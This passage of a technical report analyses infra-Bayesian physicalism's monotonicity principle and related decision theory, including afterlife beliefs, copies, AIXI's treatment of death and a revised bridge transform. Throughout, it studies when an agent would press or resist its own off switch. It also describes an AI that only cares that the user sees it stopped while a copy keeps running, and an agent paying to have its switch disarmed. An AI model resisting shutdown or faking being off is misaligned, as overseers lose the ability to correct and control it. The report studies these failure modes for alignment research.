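A commenter on Kosoy's review offered a different kind of support, suggesting that evolution may explain why humans break the principle even if it holds for ideal agents.

Our ancestors sometimes faced situations that could reduce their chances of reproducing almost to zero. Evolution gave them strong aversions to these situations, which in the commenter's account work like parts of the mind whose only goal is to escape certain kinds of intense suffering. These aversions usually kept people alive, but an aversion that strong can become a wish to die. This reduced reproduction only slightly, because it happened mostly when things were already so bad that the person was unlikely to have more descendants. On this view, the wish is a side effect of a crude mechanism, and people probably wouldn't keep it after full reflection. The commenter thought that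 if evolution could produce brains with unlimited computing power, it would never make an agent that preferred not to exist.

The commenter called this explanation "pretty handwave-y" and did not claim much confidence in it. It plausibly explains where some wishes to die come from, but it does not show that those wishes are mistaken. Evolution also gave people the wish to live, because that wish too helped their ancestors reproduce. If this origin discredits the wish to die, it also discredits the wish to live, which a defender of the principle can hardly want.

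The remark about unlimited computing power has a related weakness. It concerns the minds that evolution would favour, which are the ones that leave the most descendants. People who reflect on their preferences begin from what they themselves care about, and they have no obligation to end up caring about descendants. (Nor does evolution always favour survival. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies of it, and the colony of her relatives benefits.)

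The account also doesn't cover some preferences. Kosoy and Appel's example of a human preference that violates the principle is that we can imagine worlds we would call net negative. A comfortable person can make that judgement about strangers, with no pain to escape from. Anyone arguing that the judgement would disappear on reflection would have to say what the person has got wrong, and an explanation based on pain doesn't suggest what that could be.

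The same commenter felt that the principle fitted some earlier thoughts about anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence. Several anthropic paradoxes had suggested to the commenter that "amount of existence" might be a kind of fundamental currency, and a theory in which existing is always good seemed to support that idea. The fit is weaker than it seems because IBP doesn't count copies. A thousand identical copies are worth exactly as much as one, and only new histories can add value.

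### The wish to die as a belief about what follows

The afterlife reading leaves the agent's values unchanged and uses its beliefs to explain why it might prefer death to a bad life. Kosoy and Appel point out that death is irreversible and that every death is the agent's first, so the agent is always uncertain about the outcome. Unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to hypotheses on which the apparent death isn't real. Those hypotheses make dying look better than the worst case. The preference may then come from a prior biased towards not believing in death. Kosoy and Appel think similar reasoning applies to agents that care about more than themselves, if death is replaced by the destruction of everything that matters to them.

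Here is how it works with numbers, chosen for illustration. Let the worst possible loss be 1, and let the agent's past be such that stopping for good now would cost it the full 1. It gives probability 0.1 to a hypothesis on which its program goes on running after the apparent end, with a loss of 0.2. Stopping then scores

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.2=0.92.$$

If the alternative is to continue a life with a loss of 0.95, the agent chooses to stop, and this choice does not violate the monotonicity principle.

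The 0.1 has to be an ordinary probability, assigned to a hypothesis on which the later history definitely runs. If the agent had only Knightian uncertainty about an afterlife, a monotone loss would make it plan for the case in which nothing follows.

This agent wants the continuation with a loss of 0.2. We can check this by offering it the same switch with a guarantee that nothing follows. Stopping would then have a loss of 1, so the agent would keep the life with a loss of 0.95. An agent that wanted its own absence would not object to the guarantee, and might give something up to get it. By the condition for stopping given earlier, the agent has not stopped in the one case in ten that makes the switch attractive. The reading therefore explains why a monotone agent might press a switch, but it does not give an example of an agent that prefers non-execution.

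It also requires a stronger belief in an afterlife when the life in question is less terrible. If the afterlife has probability p and loss 0.2, stopping has an expected loss of 1 − 0.8p. Stopping is then better than a life with loss 0.95 if p exceeds 0.0625, but better than a life with loss 0.5 only if p exceeds 0.625. The wish to die should therefore be strongest in people who are confident of a pleasant afterlife, and absent in people who are sure there is none. Yet some people who are as sure as anyone can be that death is the end would still prefer it to certain lives. A defender can reply that their choices reveal a belief they don't know they have, but then no preference could count against the principle.

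The fear of hell is even harder to accommodate, because people who believe in hell generally regard it as much worse than ceasing to exist. Under the principle, no afterlife can be worse than nothing, since nothing is already the worst case. If we replace the 0.9 chance of nothing with a 0.9 chance of the worst torment the loss function can describe, the score is still 0.92 and the agent is exactly as willing to die. Adding beliefs about an afterlife can make death look better to a monotone agent, but not worse.

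Dying can't correct the belief, either. The agent learns that it was right if something follows, but if nothing does, its program is no longer running and it can't observe that it was wrong. Evidence gathered beforehand can still lower the probability p, and an agent that studies its own hardware will probably come to doubt that anything runs its program once the hardware is gone. By the time p has dropped to 0.06, stopping has a loss of 0.952, and the agent again prefers the life with a loss of 0.95. A designer who relied on this mechanism for shutdown would be relying on a belief that the agent is likely to lose as it learns.

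### How badly would a monotone AI serve its user?

One can also accept the principle for AI systems while thinking it wrong about human values, if the practical difference is small. Kosoy and Appel argue, with some hesitation, that the difference is small.

Kosoy and Appel imagine an AI that has somehow learned its user's loss function. In their toy model, the user cares about the history of a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, and may well consider some histories worse than no history. The AI can't use such a loss directly, so it uses the monotone version, built in the same way as the loss of the agent that wants gliders. They think the result will be pretty close to optimal by the user's standards in all probable scenarios. If the universe computes a single complete world, the AI rates it just as the user does. They name two exceptions.

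An AI that follows the principle can choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future. Defenders of the principle answer that if these are the only options left, something has probably gone terribly wrong already.

The AI can also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, at least one good and some bad, because it judges the whole collection by the best of them. It usually has no incentive to do this, but the paper describes an exception in which the AI serves several users and looks for a compromise. It might give Alice and Bob separate worlds and conclude that both have what they want, even if Alice's world is full of things that Bob considers atrocities.

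They add that the problems may be milder for methods that never learn the user's loss function, such as those that build a capable system from imitations of a person. They also say the whole question needs more careful analysis, because they could easily have overlooked some failure modes.

At least one more comes from probabilities, as a calculation made for this report shows. Suppose the user's loss is 0 for a good future, 10 for an empty universe, 20 for a bleak world that is worse than an empty one, and 3,000 for the worst world the loss function can describe. The AI uses the same losses, except that it has to treat the empty universe as the worst case and assign it a loss of 3,000. It has to choose between two plans. One gives a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of the empty universe, and the other leads to the bleak world for certain.

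| Plan | User's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% good future, 1% extinction | 0.1 | 30 |
| Bleak world for certain | 20 | 20 |

The AI chooses the bleak world even though nothing has gone terribly wrong beforehand, since a plan with a 99% chance of success was available. If the worst describable world had a loss of 100, the AI would score the risky plan at 1 and agree with the user. The two plans would tie if that loss were 2,000. So how well a monotone AI serves its user in ordinary decisions under risk depends on the loss of the worst describable world, a number the user may hardly have thought about. A designer could cap the user's losses at 100. The AI would then make the right choice here, but it would no longer distinguish between worlds with losses beyond the cap.

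## The cases for blaming worst-case reasoning or the missing first-person view

Someone who thinks the monotonicity principle is wrong can blame a part of the theory other than the bridge transform. David Matolcsi blames its worst-case reasoning. Kosoy and Appel's suggestion that humans are not perfect physicalists is a reason to blame the theory's lack of a first-person view instead.

### Copies inside quarks

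The April 2023 essay that argued against the opportunity-cost defence is by Matolcsi, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index. Its main claim is that the principle isn't peculiar to physicalism, because any infra-Bayesian agent will end up with it, given a fairly common view about identical copies.

On this view, torturing a person and a perfect clone of him in exactly the same way is not twice as bad as torturing one of them. Matolcsi only needs to assume that badness grows more slowly than the number of copies. It might stop growing after the first copy, as in IBP, or grow like a logarithm or a square root. He reports that most people he asked agreed.

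He then offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. In the agent's worst case, as Matolcsi describes it, the places the agent has never observed, such as the insides of quarks, already contain vast numbers of copies of this person suffering this torture, so one more copy makes the outcome almost no worse. Ice creams are good, so the worst case contains no unseen ones. The child's ice cream therefore counts in full, and the agent accepts the offer.

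Suppose that n copies of an experience have a total value or badness of log(1 + n), using the natural log. The first copy adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the millionth about 0.000001. Suppose also that the agent's hypotheses allow up to 999,999 unseen copies, and that a torture weighs 1,000 times as much as an ice cream. The new victim then adds 0.001 to the agent's loss, while the ice cream is worth 0.69. A Bayesian who expected 999,999 unseen copies of both would also count the new torture as 0.001, but the ice cream as only 0.000001, and would refuse. Matolcsi makes the same comparison without numbers. He concedes that many theories have trouble with a very large universe, but says that only the infra-Bayesian agent assumes that this universe is full of torture and has no ice cream.

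The logarithm gives a weaker result than the monotonicity principle. IBP's own rule makes the agent's indifference exact, but with the logarithm the agent would refuse if a torture weighed a million times as much as an ice cream, because the new victim would add 1 to the loss. The logarithm also needs a limit on the number of unseen copies, because without one both choices have an infinite worst-case loss and the agent can't compare them.

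The same reasoning applies to an agent that dislikes running. It assumes that 999,999 unseen copies of its program are already running, so ending the one visible copy reduces its loss by about 0.000001. Strictly speaking, it prefers to stop. But if pressing the switch adds 0.01 to its loss, it will press only if its hypotheses allow at most 98 unseen copies.

The agent's decision to stop doesn't guarantee that the program stops, even though identical copies make identical choices and the agent therefore decides for all of them. A decision to stop takes effect only through something physical, such as a switch. In the worst case, the unseen copies choose "off", but nothing is connected to their choice and the program goes on running.

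Kosoy replied that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. IBP assumes this, but infra-Bayesian agents in general need not. If an agent's hypotheses allow at most three unseen copies, ending the visible copy reduces the loss by 0.22. If they allow none, ending it reduces the loss by the full 0.69.

In another exchange under the essay, one commenter worried that an agent that always assumes the worst would do all kinds of horrible things, since each would still be better than what it expected. Another replied that the agent can see that the chair in the room isn't broken, so it concludes that some law protects the chair, at least for now, and has no reason to break it. The pessimism matters for things the agent can't observe, such as the absence of copies inside quarks, so the worst case still includes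 those copies.

Kosoy's reply seems correct, and it weakens the essay's diagnosis. Planning for the worst causes this problem only when the agent can never rule out further copies. In IBP, the agent can't rule them out because of the bridge transform, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* replaces.

Matolcsi points out that his version of the problem disappears if every copy counts in full. Ending one instance then makes the same difference however many others there are, as long as their number has some limit, so an agent that dislikes running will strictly prefer to stop. IBP would need reworking to allow this. One commenter favoured counting copies in full for a different reason, arguing that caring less about repeated experiences builds curiosity into the agent's values. An agent with those values would fill the universe with the best lives it could find, then move on to less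 satisfying ones when it ran out of sufficiently different good lives, whereas a utilitarian would repeat the best. Someone replied that they preferred the variety.

### A less pessimistic agent

If planning for the worst is the problem, the agent could do it less. Kosoy's notes on infra-Bayesian theory discuss a rule, usually named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, that averages the worst case and the best:

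$$\text{score}=t\times\text{worst expected loss}+(1-t)\times\text{best expected loss}.$$

Setting t = 1 gives the usual infra-Bayesian rule. Kosoy believes that agents using any fixed t between 0 and 1 can still learn, meaning that their performance approaches the best their rule allows. She also believes that many other rules lack this property. She says she has not written out all the proofs.

This rule changes the result for the switch that works nine times out of ten. The calculation is ours and considers only contributions whose weights add up to 1. For the agent that loses 1 if its next step runs, the worst expected loss is still 1 whether or not it presses the switch, but pressing lowers the best expected loss from 1 to 0.1. Pressing therefore scores t + 0.1(1 − t) and leaving the switch alone scores 1. The difference is 0.9(1 − t), so the agent strictly prefers stopping whenever t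 is below 1. With t = 0.9, it would accept up to 0.09 of extra loss to press the switch.

So the exact indifference depends on total pessimism. But Kosoy also shows that a mixed rule of this kind is equivalent to ordinary pessimism with different beliefs. The new beliefs give weight t to the agent's original set of distributions and weight 1 − t to the single distribution most favourable to the action the mixed rule recommends. A pure pessimist with these beliefs will choose an action that the mixed rule also counts as best.

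For the switch, the most favourable distribution is one on which the program runs nowhere whenever the switch works. An agent with t = 0.9 therefore behaves like a pessimist who assigns probability 0.1 to knowing that the program runs nowhere if the switch works. The bridge transform never produces such a belief, because it always lets weight move to cases where more is running. The apparent change of attitude is therefore a change in what the agent believes about idle programs, and the theory does not determine how large that change should be.

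### Pessimism measured from a neutral baseline

A commenter on Matolcsi's essay wanted to keep the pessimism but change the point it pushes towards. They think planning for the worst usually makes sense because most situations people care about are already well arranged. For example, random changes to a human body or a city nearly always make it worse.

This stops being true when things are worse than chance would make them. On a test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20%, but someone who deliberately picks wrong answers scores 0%, so random changes to those answers would raise the score. Meteorites would likewise improve a minefield by setting off some of the mines. The commenter concluded that worst-case reasoning leads to the wrong choice in any world that someone has arranged to be terrible, where sabotage is likely to do good.

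The proposed remedy, "Meso-Bayesianism", assigns utility 0 to the world in a state of maximum disorder. The agent then assumes that whatever it doesn't control will push utility towards 0, from above or from below. The commenter did not know how this would affect the proofs of infra-Bayesian theory, and the proposal includes no worked mathematics. Some of its consequences are still easy to derive, and we derive them here.

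The reading on which the agent expects whichever possible outcome is nearest to 0 fails, because it can make the agent prefer the worse of two plans. Suppose plan A might end at −3 or +2, and plan B at −1 or +2. B is never worse than A, but the outcome nearest to 0 is +2 for A and −1 for B, so the agent would prefer A.

A better reading uses expected utilities over a convex set, as infra-Bayesian theory does elsewhere. A set that contains −3 and +2 then also contains a mixture with an expected utility of exactly 0, so both plans score 0. In general, a plan's score is the median of its lowest expected utility, its highest expected utility, and 0. The agent no longer prefers the worse plan, but it gives the same score to all plans whose expected utility could be either positive or negative. It would choose a plan whose expected utility could be anything from −1,000 to +1 over one whose expected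 utility is certain to be −1.

Suppose the utility is −1 if the agent's next step runs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that a fully disordered universe runs nothing, so its utility is 0. Leaving the switch alone scores −1. Pressing it gives an expected utility between −1 and −0.1, which scores −0.1. The agent therefore prefers pressing by a margin of 0.9, exactly as an agent with ordinary probabilities would.

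But this result depends on where the baseline lies. If the disordered universe had a utility of −2 on the same scale, we would have to add 2 to every utility to set that universe's to 0. Leaving the switch alone would then score 1, and pressing it would give something between 1 and 1.9, which also scores 1 in the worst case, so the agent would be indifferent again. It can want to stop only if its running is worse than the disordered state, so a designer would need to know how bad that state is.

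We also don't know whether an agent using the neutral-baseline rule could learn. Kosoy lists as an open problem whether any rules are learnable other than the mixed rules just described and rules under which added uncertainty never makes a situation look worse. The neutral-baseline rule is in neither group.

### Which copy one will be

Kosoy and Appel's suggestion about humans does not change the pessimism. If humans are Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe, a physical hypothesis doesn't cover everything they want to know. They may need to add what Kosoy and Appel call a "theory of epiphenomena", which would predict, for example, which of several copies a person will experience being. An epiphenomenon is something physical events produce that has no effects of its own. If a machine copies someone into a red room and a green room, the physical description is complete once it includes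 both copies, but the person about to enter the machine may still ask which room to expect.

Kosoy and Appel do not develop the idea, but the two-room example shows what it would change. With one copy in red rooms (a loss of 2) and another in green rooms (a loss of 8), IBP gives the universe a loss of 2. A theory that gave the agent an even chance of being either copy would give the average, 5. Adding the green copy would then raise the loss from 2 to 5 and give the agent a reason to prevent it, which the monotonicity principle forbids. But a theory about which copy the agent will be doesn't apply when there are no copies.

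A model in Kosoy's notes shows how part of such a theory could work. The model has a population of robots, each a reinforcement learning agent. Whenever a robot acts, the environment may replace it with several robots, each with its own state and memory. The value of a policy is the expected utility of a robot drawn at random from the population at a late time.

In Kosoy's simplest example, a robot in state 0 becomes a robot in state 1, and a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. We start with one robot in state 0. After two steps, half the robots remember the sequence 0, 1, 0 and half remember 0, 1, 1. After three steps, a third have memories that begin with 0, 1, 0 and two thirds have memories that begin with 0, 1, 1. The probability of a past event therefore depends on when we pick a robot at random, so no single Bayesian hypothesis is right at both times.

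When the robots can also choose actions, the frequencies can depend on what they do later. In another of Kosoy's examples, a fair coin determines each robot's state. If the robots' next action duplicates those in state 0, two thirds of the population will remember state 0. If it duplicates those in state 1, only a third will. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can handle both problems by treating the sampling time as Knightian uncertainty and taking the robots' policy into account. Kosoy thinks the same results should hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots. If so, an agent could reason well without first deciding how to count minds.

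Kosoy doesn't apply the model to stopping, but we can. In her first definition, an action produces a string of new states, and an empty string would mean that the robot has no successor. If two robots have utilities of 1 and 0, their average is 0.5. A policy under which badly off robots choose deletion raises the average to 1, so the agent strictly prefers it, but the better-off robot keeps running. If every robot were deleted, the average would be 0 divided by 0. The model therefore allows a preference for fewer copies but doesn't define the value of the program running nowhere.

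### Making the user the privileged agent

Kosoy has also proposed "transcartesian" agents, in which the privileged point of view belongs to the AI's user. She argued that an AI trying to infer its user's values will go wrong if it assumes the user is a physicalist when the user is in fact Cartesian. She takes this possibility seriously because people find the monotonicity principle so counterintuitive.

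A transcartesian AI describes physics and computations as IBP does, but each hypothesis also includes a mapping from physical states to the user's life, and the loss depends on that life:

$$\tau:\Phi\to(A_0\times O_0)^{\le\omega},\qquad L:(A_0\times O_0)^{\le\omega}\to\mathbb{R}.$$

Here A₀ and O₀ are the user's possible actions and observations, and the exponent allows a history to be finite or infinite. The mapping must be consistent with the user's program, so whenever τ records an action, the user's code must output that action on the history before it. The loss does not have to satisfy any monotonicity condition. A life that ends is a finite history, which can have any loss. If a user assigns a loss of 10 to death and 20 to unending torment, the AI can also rank death as the lesser loss, which an AI with a monotone loss could not do.

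Such an AI can also prefer to press its own off switch. Suppose the loss is 1 if the user sees the AI running and 0 if the user sees a dark screen. Pressing the switch that works nine times out of ten has an expected loss of 0.1, and not pressing it has a loss of 1. Unseen copies make no difference, because α does not appear in the loss.

For the same reason, though, the AI only wants the user to see that it has stopped. A copy on a distant server adds nothing to its loss if the user never finds out, and a switch that only blanks the screen is as good as one that works. Kosoy allows hybrid loss functions that depend on α as well as on the user's history, but she requires them to be monotone in α. For any given user history, a universe that runs fewer programs never has a lower loss, so a hybrid loss that made the AI care whether it was really off would make it prefer to be on.

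The design also brings back the bridge rules that IBP was meant to avoid, since τ has to locate the user in the physical world. Kosoy accepts that a transcartesian AI might come to believe it is in a simulation when a physicalist would find that unlikely. She doesn't regard this as an alignment problem, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. But the user might not, since many people have learned to reason like physicalists about at least some questions. For example, somebody with a towel over their head does not suspect that the constants of nature have changed, and wouldn't want their AI to suspect it either.

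### How a Cartesian theory can put a value on death

A fully Cartesian theory has no physical account of the agent's destruction, but it can allow the agent's observations to end. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this in AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learning agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones.

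AIXI predicts its next observation using a semimeasure, a function whose probabilities can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further action. For example, if the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying.

The agent provably treats a 0.1 chance of death exactly like a 0.1 chance of entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. The zero arises because the agent adds up rewards only along histories that continue, not because a designer chose it. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will never take an action that is certain to kill it if some alternative has positive value. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, death becomes the best possible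 outcome, and an agent whose rewards are all negative takes a lethal action whenever one is available.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does. It can here because the value of death stays at 0. Subtracting 1, for example, turns a reward of 0.6 per step into −0.4, so a future that was better than death becomes worse than death.

A designer who wants neither extreme can add an explicit death state and choose its reward. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and death has a reward of −0.5 per step, the agent prefers death to a life at −0.7 and prefers a life at −0.2 to death. The first of these is a strict preference for stopping, the kind that many people have and that the monotonicity principle rules out. But it concerns only a single stream of observations. AIXI cannot represent a second computer running the same program, so it cannot prefer that its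 program run nowhere.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device. An agent designed this way would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that a reasonably safe way for it to self-destruct would be hard to design.

AIXI also can't learn from its own death. Suppose the true environment kills it with probability 0.1 at every step, and AIXI considers another environment that is the same except that it never kills. Each step AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment against the safe one by 0.9, so after 20 steps they have fallen to 12% of their starting value. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually takes, goes to 0 in the long run. By the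 same reasoning, an AIXI that wanted to stop and kept pressing an unreliable switch would lose confidence in the switch each time it failed, even if the switch's reliability never changed.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as interpreting it as death. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's chance of dying. On their alternative, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and evaluates its prospects with a Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that aren't additive. In this case, that amounts to assuming the worst distribution.

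Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's standard value function as a special case of this approach. That makes sense if the lowest reward is 0, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, interpreting the missing probability as death and interpreting it as ignorance give different values. (This comparison is ours.) Death is still worth 0, but the worst continuation now gives −1 at every step. An agent that interprets the missing probability as ignorance no longer seeks the end of its observations, because it evaluates that end as the worst continuation. Kosoy and Appel's loss for a selfish agent also evaluates an unfinished life by its worst continuation.

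## The case for replacing the bridge transform

The monotonicity principle depends on the original bridge transform never ruling out that further computations are running. With a transform that could rule them out, the theory could drop the principle and keep its worst-case reasoning and physicalist point of view. Kosoy and Appel mentioned such a change in 2021 as a "cheap way out" but did not develop it. It would keep only the transform's maximal points, the cases where as little as possible is running, and all mixtures of those points. Kosoy later worked out a full version, and Marcus Ogren published it with proofs in April 2025 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits her with all of the mathematics.

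On this view, the principle is an artefact of how the original bridge transform is defined. That transform admits everything that passes the test in Definition 1.1, including cases in which additional programs are running although nothing in the physics indicates that they are. Kosoy describes the new version as postulating that a program doesn't run unless the belief about physics contains a reason why it must.

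### Which beliefs about running programs are coherent

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* begins with beliefs about running programs and leaves physics for later. Let H be a belief about pairs (y, α), that is, about program outputs and manifest facts. Definition 3 calls H a computationalist hypothesis if

$$\operatorname{supp}H\subseteq\mathrm{el}\Gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad \chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma}\,(s\times\mathrm{id}_{2^{\Gamma}})_{*}\,H\subseteq H\quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma .$$

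The first condition requires y to belong to α. The second requires that applying the original bridge transform's operation of replacement and deletion to any contribution in H gives a result that is also in H.

Suppose there are three computational universes, and H allows the case in which universe 1 is true and physics leaves all three open. Then H must also allow the cases in which universe 2 or universe 3 is true, with all three still open. The case in which universe 1 is true and physics leaves only universe 1 open adds no such requirement, because every rule that changes which universe is true deletes that case. The agent therefore cannot be sure of a program's output unless that output is manifest. In Ogren's example, a hypothesis can't contain the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something computes 7 × 9 somewhere. This is less odd if the agent got the answer by multiplying, because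 then the computation did run.

The condition also prevents the agent from assigning odds to the output of an idle program. If H contains "idle, with a fair coin deciding between 0 and 1", it must also contain "idle, and certainly 0", because the rule that turns every universe into 0 converts the first into the second. The agent can still assign odds to the output of a running program. For example, it can put half the weight on "0, and manifestly 0" and half on "1, and manifestly 1", because the same rule deletes the second half and leaves a smaller contribution that H already contains.

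Kosoy reads the definition as two requirements. Logically equivalent programs must run together or not at all, and if the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must run too. Ogren proves a version of the second requirement as Proposition 4. Let A be any set of computational universes, and suppose that in every case H allows, y belongs to A exactly when α has some chosen property. Then every α in H lies wholly inside or wholly outside A.

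Suppose a builder works out whether an agent's first action would be "stay" or "off", and builds the machine only if the answer is "stay". Let A be the universes in which the answer is "stay", and let the chosen property be that the agent's second step runs. By Proposition 4, the first action is manifest even if the builder never builds the machine, because the builder's calculation already counts as running the first step. The agent can therefore choose to have no second step, but it can't choose never to have run. The condition for stopping given earlier has the same asymmetry, since it requires everything up to the last action to be manifest.

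Beliefs that satisfied the old theory's condition also satisfy this one. Ogren proves that intersections, probability-weighted mixtures and convex hulls of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses. Kosoy points out that the old class was not closed under all of these operations. An agent that cannot decide between two hypotheses can now combine them under Knightian uncertainty and still have a legitimate hypothesis. Ogren calls results of this kind weak evidence that the concept is natural, which seems right.

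### Building the conservative transform

An agent usually starts with a belief Θ that ties program outputs to physical states, rather than with beliefs about α, so it needs a transform to work out what is running. The conservative bridge transform of Definition 5 does this in four steps. We illustrate each one with the switch that works nine times out of ten, using a single program, with output 0 or 1, to stand for the agent's next step. The calculations with the switch are ours.

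The starting point is the original transform, Br(Θ), with the ordering from Proposition 2.4, in which contributions with less running stand higher. For the output 0, Br(Θ) contains these two contributions among others:

- 0.9 on "output 0, α = {0, 1}, dark screen" and 0.1 on "output 0, α = {0}, screen shows 0";
- 0.9 on "output 0, α = {0}, dark screen" and 0.1 on "output 0, α = {0}, screen shows 0".

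The physics and the output are the same in both cases. In the first, the program runs only if the switch fails. In the second, it runs either way, so the second is lower in the order.

The next step keeps only the maximal contributions, which are the ones with nothing above them. This removes the second contribution in the list, and with it the worst case that made the old agent indifferent to the switch. The maximal contributions are the first one in the list, its counterpart for the output 1, and the mixtures of the two. None of them can be changed so that less computation is running. Weight on "screen shows 0" cannot move to α = {0, 1}, because the rule that turns every universe into 1 would then produce a screen showing 0 when the output is 1, which Θ excludes.

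The maximal contributions by themselves need not satisfy the second condition of Definition 3. The transform therefore takes each of them, applies every rule s with the usual deletions, and adds the results:

$$\Omega=\big\{\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s\times\mathrm{id}_{2^{\Gamma}\times\Phi})_{*}\,\omega\;:\;s:\Gamma\to\Gamma,\ \omega\in\Omega_{\max}\big\},$$

where Ω_max is the set of maximal contributions. For the switch, this produces nothing beyond smaller versions of contributions already there.

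The last step adds all mixtures and limits of members of Ω, and then every contribution that assigns no more weight to any triple than one of these does. The smaller contributions are formed by removing weight, without moving any to a smaller α, so this step does not restore the discarded cases.

### What the proofs establish

Proposition 2 confirms that the construction works: if we discard the physical states from the result, what remains is always a computationalist hypothesis.

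The conservative transform leaves a hypothesis unchanged when it already describes which facts are manifest, that is, when the "physical state" is simply α and Θ is itself a computationalist hypothesis (Proposition 3). For example, take a belief that a yes-or-no program certainly does not run, with Knightian uncertainty about its output. The conservative transform returns that belief unchanged, whereas the original transform adds the case in which the program runs. An agent that already knew exactly which facts were manifest would therefore lose some of that knowledge under the original transform.

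Corollary 1 follows because the transform returns every computationalist hypothesis unchanged. Every such hypothesis is therefore the output of the transform for some Θ, including those on which particular programs are not running. The proof uses a list of manifest facts as the physical description, so the corollary alone doesn't guarantee that an agent which starts from atoms or lamps will ever come to believe that a program is idle. In simple cases, though, such an agent can. For the lamp with the cut wire, the conservative transform makes the program certainly idle if the agent has total Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

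One further property bears on how much the revision changes. Everything in the conservative transform also belongs to the original one, because the original already satisfies the closure conditions that the later steps restore. The conservative transform also keeps every maximal contribution. A nonnegative loss that obeys the monotonicity principle always reaches its highest expected value at a maximal contribution, so both transforms give it the same expected loss. (This argument is ours. It covers the scoring of policies too, because a larger α never makes a pair inconsistent with a policy.)

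So an agent whose loss was already monotone behaves exactly as before. The selfish agent of Definition 3.1 still treats death as the worst outcome, and the agent that loses 1 if its next step doesn't run will still accept up to 0.9 of extra loss to have the switch disarmed. Under the new transform, an agent can prefer to stop, but a designer would still have to put that preference into its loss function.

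### The switch under the new transform

For the agent that loses 1 if its next step runs, only the 0.1 on "screen shows 0" (or its counterpart for the output 1) now contributes to the worst case, so its score is 0.1. The table, calculated for this report, compares this with the agent's score under the original transform and with the opposite agent's score.

| Probability that the switch works | Loses 1 if the step runs, original transform | Loses 1 if the step runs, conservative transform | Loses 1 if the step is idle, either transform |
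|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The agent, which was indifferent to every switch, now strictly prefers the 0.99 switch to the 0.9 switch and would accept up to 0.09 of extra loss to have it. If the effort of pressing adds 0.01 to the agent's loss, its loss is 0.11 if it presses the 0.9 switch and 1 if it doesn't, so it presses.

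These figures compare situations, but an agent has to compare its own policies, so we can check that the preference survives when the program includes both choices, as in the earlier example with eight computational universes. The agent first chooses "stay" or "off", and "off" works with probability 0.9. The screen records this choice and any later output. If the agent chooses "stay", its next output is manifest and it loses 1. If it chooses "off" and this works, physics leaves open all four universes containing "off", so neither later output is manifest and it loses 0. If "off" fails, the next step runs and the agent loses 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 for "off" and 1 for "stay", whereas under the original transform it is 1 for both.

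The same reasoning applies beyond switches. Suppose the agent has total Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, and the probability of each physical outcome depends only on chance and on what the agent has done. For any outcome, all the computational universes that agree with the agent's outputs along the history that occurred give that outcome the same probability, so its entire weight can go to the α that contains all of them. Only the steps the agent took then count as running, and a policy's score is its ordinary expected loss. This holds for any nonnegative loss that depends only on the history the agent lived through, even if that history ended early. Kosoy and Appel's Corollary 4.3 gave a similar agreement with the Cartesian theory only for agents that live to the horizon.

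### Selfish agents with several copies

A selfish agent no longer has to judge a universe by its own best-off copy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that the new version allows many kinds of loss function for an agent with several copies, but doesn't list them. Three obvious candidates are the worst-off copy's loss, the average loss across copies, and the total loss.

We can try them on the agent that visits two rooms, where a life in two red rooms has a loss of 2 and a life in two green rooms has a loss of 8. For the sum, a designer has to choose the loss of a neutral life, which we set at 5. Each life then adds its loss minus 5 to a starting value of 10, which keeps every loss in the table positive.

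| What the universe runs | Best-off copy | Worst-off copy | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–red only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| green–green only | 8 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| both | 2 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| no copy | 8 or more | free choice | free choice | 10 |

Adding the green–green copy to the red–red one now lowers every measure except the value of the best-off copy. The sum also ranks an empty universe above one with only the green–green life and below one with only the red–red life. Many people would rank miserable and happy lives this way, but the monotonicity principle forbids it. "Copies" still means copies with different histories.

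The designer can also choose the value of a life that ends early. In the original theory, an agent that stops after one red room has a loss of 5, as if the missing room had been green. Suppose the designer assigns a missing room a loss of 2.5, halfway between red (1) and green (4). Stopping after a red room then has a loss of 3.5. If the next room will be red with probability q, continuing has an expected loss of 5 − 3q. The agent prefers to stop when q is below 0.5 and to continue when it is above 0.5. Under the original rule, it preferred to continue for every q above 0.

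This makes the agent's attitude to stopping depend on a number that someone chooses, like the reward for the explicit death state in AIXI. But an IBP agent's loss can depend on whether the agent's program runs anywhere on a later history, not only on a single stream of observations.

### Computations an agent would rather not run

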